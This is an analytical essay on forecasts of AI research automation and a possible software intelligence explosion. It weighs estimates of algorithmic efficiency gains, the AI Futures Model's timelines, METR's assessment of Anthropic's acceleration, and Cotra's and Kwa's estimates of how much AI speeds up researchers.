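A higher estimate of efficiency gains raises r because the same research appears to have achieved more. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, and according to the Epoch AI essay they rely on a gain of 3× a year. Ho writes that using 10× instead should raise them several-fold. In this formula, r depends on the logarithm of the gain, so it rises by a factor of 2.1. Even that increase assumes research effort grew equally fast over the periods behind both figures, and Ho suspects that efficiency progress has sped up recently.

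Scale-dependent innovations lower r because part of the measured gain came from spending more compute on inventions that already existed. Forethought's comparison of efficiency gains with and without growth in compute suggests that this part is about half of the gain. The two corrections would then almost cancel out. After weighing both, Ho considers a software explosion less likely, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of efficiency progress in one year at about 15%.

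The correction for scale may be too large, because it depends on how often a developer measures progress. Davidson gives a hypothetical design that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who compares methods years apart will credit research with much of the gain that came from growth in compute. But if the advantage rises steadily between those two points and compute grows fourfold a year, a developer who measures every three months wrongly credits research with a gain of only about 4% each time. AI companies probably do measure every few months, as Davidson argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), so the effect on their own estimates should be small. This is a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it. The argument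 also applies less to outsiders' estimates of r, which use public trends over many years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the feedback into two processes. More capable AI can take over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work on the tasks it has already taken over. In the model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can substitute for the other. Recent capability progress looks fast enough, while efficiency progress is close to the borderline. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur, more than any other parameter.

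### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

Scott Alexander's newsletter also describes how *AI 2027* answers the objection that a compute shortage would hold back automated research. If half of past progress came from algorithms, and AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast while compute did not grow, overall progress would be about five times as fast. This estimate depends heavily on the one-half share and on efficiency gains not needing larger training runs.

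The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has built a successor called the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model places this milestone at some level of effective compute and calculates when the leading company will reach that level.

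The group initially set that level using METR's time horizons. It was unsure which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about how quickly horizons lengthen as effective compute grows. In August 2026 the group added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work.

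In a simplified version of the uplift method, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The estimate of present uplift is poorly supported. METR had measured 1.04× to 1.2×, which it thought too low, while Anthropic's staff had reported 4×.

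All three methods gave similar dates in the full model. With other adjustments, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these forecasts for the automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
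| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

By August the group's website showed ECI by default, partly because the idea that training compute alone determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught". The model still uses effective compute internally and converts it to ECI using a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, matched to a current score of 161 and a pace of 15 points a year.

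This conversion makes the date less sensitive to the efficiency rate. A target 30 points away is two years away at the current pace, however much of that pace comes from efficiency. The split between compute and efficiency matters when compute growth changes. If compute grows 5× a year, efficiency accounts for about 6 of the 15 points gained each year if it grows 3× a year, and about 9 if it grows 10×. Progress would slow to those yearly gains if compute stopped growing and efficiency continued as before. The split also affects how much faster progress becomes when AI speeds up research.

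The group has also compared its scenario with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take somewhat longer because they thought growth in training compute and research staff would slow.

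### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic persuaded Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to shorten their forecasts sharply. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that AI was behind perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). By that measure, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

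The new forecasts concern a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human ones without AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
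|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

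With the last method, the forecast depends heavily on METR's figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4%. Filtering the simulations therefore discards almost all of them and bases the forecast on a few unlikely ones. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

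The other methods are not independent checks on the date, because several use Anthropic's own figures and most assume that the recent pace will last. If part of the recent rise was a one-off jump, or if Anthropic was catching up with rivals' methods, as nostalgebraist suspects, most of these dates would be too early.

### Cotra's inference from a doubled pace to tenfold uplift

Cotra used METR's report to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers. The argument starts from a doubled pace of progress and reaches an uplift of about ten:

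| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before | 2× | Partly measured, with Anthropic's index; METR's overall judgment |
| AI is the main cause | About 80% of the acceleration | METR's judgment, with the reasons redacted |
| Efficiency must improve by more than capabilities, because training compute has not sped up | 2–3× the old pace | Calculated from uncertain growth rates |
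| Researchers' labour is only half of what produces efficiency gains | 4–9× the labour | Assumed |
| New ideas become harder to find as research speeds up | About 10× | Rough judgment |

The efficiency rate enters at the third step. If training compute normally grows c-fold a year and efficiency g-fold, doubling the growth of effective compute through efficiency alone means improving efficiency faster by a factor of:

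2 + ln(c) / ln(g)

With fourfold growth in compute, this is 3.3 if efficiency normally triples each year and 2.6 if it normally rises tenfold. Slower efficiency progress in the past therefore implies a larger speed-up now.

For the fourth step, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies inputs after raising each to a power:

rate of efficiency progress = constant × labour^a × (compute for experiments)^(1 − a)

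Cotra sets a at 0.5, so if only labour changes, it has to grow by the square of the factor by which progress grows. Multiplying progress by 3.3 or 2.6 therefore takes about 11 or 7 times as much labour. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a value of 0.55 for a, which changes Cotra's range of 4–9× to 3.5–7.4×.

The final step, to about 10×, allows for diminishing returns. Each new improvement takes more work than the last, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the faster pace. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the uplift of about 12× that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

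This agreement is weak support because people can badly misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though models have improved greatly since then. METR can no longer measure the effect reliably in the same way because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks on which they expected AI to help (*Progress Report*, 2026), and many now run several AI agents at once. METR's newer pilot compared two AI models with each other, so its 1.8-fold speed-up does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

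METR researcher Thomas Kwa obtained a lower estimate from how much code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8×. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5×, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and researchers may produce code they barely need. Help with other tasks would raise the estimate.

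Kwa also estimated that doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5×. This is much lower than Cotra's 10×, mainly because Cotra's figure is for doubling overall capability progress, part of which comes from training compute, and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The estimate of 2.5× is also for the spring, several months before the period Cotra was describing.

The second step can also be challenged. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments also use compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that accounting for experimental compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Suppose labour and experimental compute grew by the same factor. With Greenblatt's exponent, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI could still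 be the indirect cause of much of the rest, because Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute if its researchers had not become more productive.

If Tadepalli is right, the case for an intelligence explosion is also weaker. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. This was partly because labour had doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in compute, which counts against the view that a shortage of compute tightly limits research. Extra experimental compute would undermine that argument. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but that does not rule out a later shortage of compute or a dependence on ever larger training runs.

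### Gains that stop applying

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, argues that efficiency gains over many years should not be multiplied at all, because many AI improvements help only with the models and tests of their own time. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, its total fruit output has not risen a thousandfold. Similarly, a better filter for web text may stop helping when larger models need all the text they can get, and data that raises scores on one year's benchmarks may do little for the next year's.

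As evidence, Nesov cites a direct comparison in which six years of refinements made the transformer about five times as efficient, or 1.3× a year. But that comparison covered only the architecture and excluded better data and mixture-of-experts designs. A critic replied that major inventions such as the transformer and the corrected scaling advice still help at larger scales, and that some comparisons show gains of about 4× a year continuing for up to three years. Both points have some merit, but they don't establish how much of a typical year's gain lasts.

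In the earlier example, suppose only half of the threefold yearly efficiency gain carries over, measured on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency then grows 1.7× a year instead of 3×, and reaching 10,000 times today's effective compute takes 4.8 years instead of 3.7. The delay is longer if a forecast extrapolates over decades or assumes that compute stops growing.

### Whether rough agreement is enough

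Ho defends these estimates by arguing that different methods all show efficiency improving several-fold a year, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in August, when the three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same date. But in both cases the methods share inputs. Most efficiency estimates use the same compute figures and ignore differences between developers. In the AI Futures Model, the same three people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

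For a forecast with a wide interval, rough agreement may still be enough. If physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year, effective compute would reach 10,000 times today's level in 1.7 to 4.4 years across Ho's whole range of 2× to 50×. That spread of less than three years is small compared with Lifland's August interval of more than four decades. Rough agreement is less adequate for claims that a particular milestone will probably arrive in 2027, because an error of a year or two could make the forecast wrong. It is also not enough to determine whether r is above 1, since plausible efficiency rates and allowances for scale in the invented example give values of r from 0.8 to 3.3.
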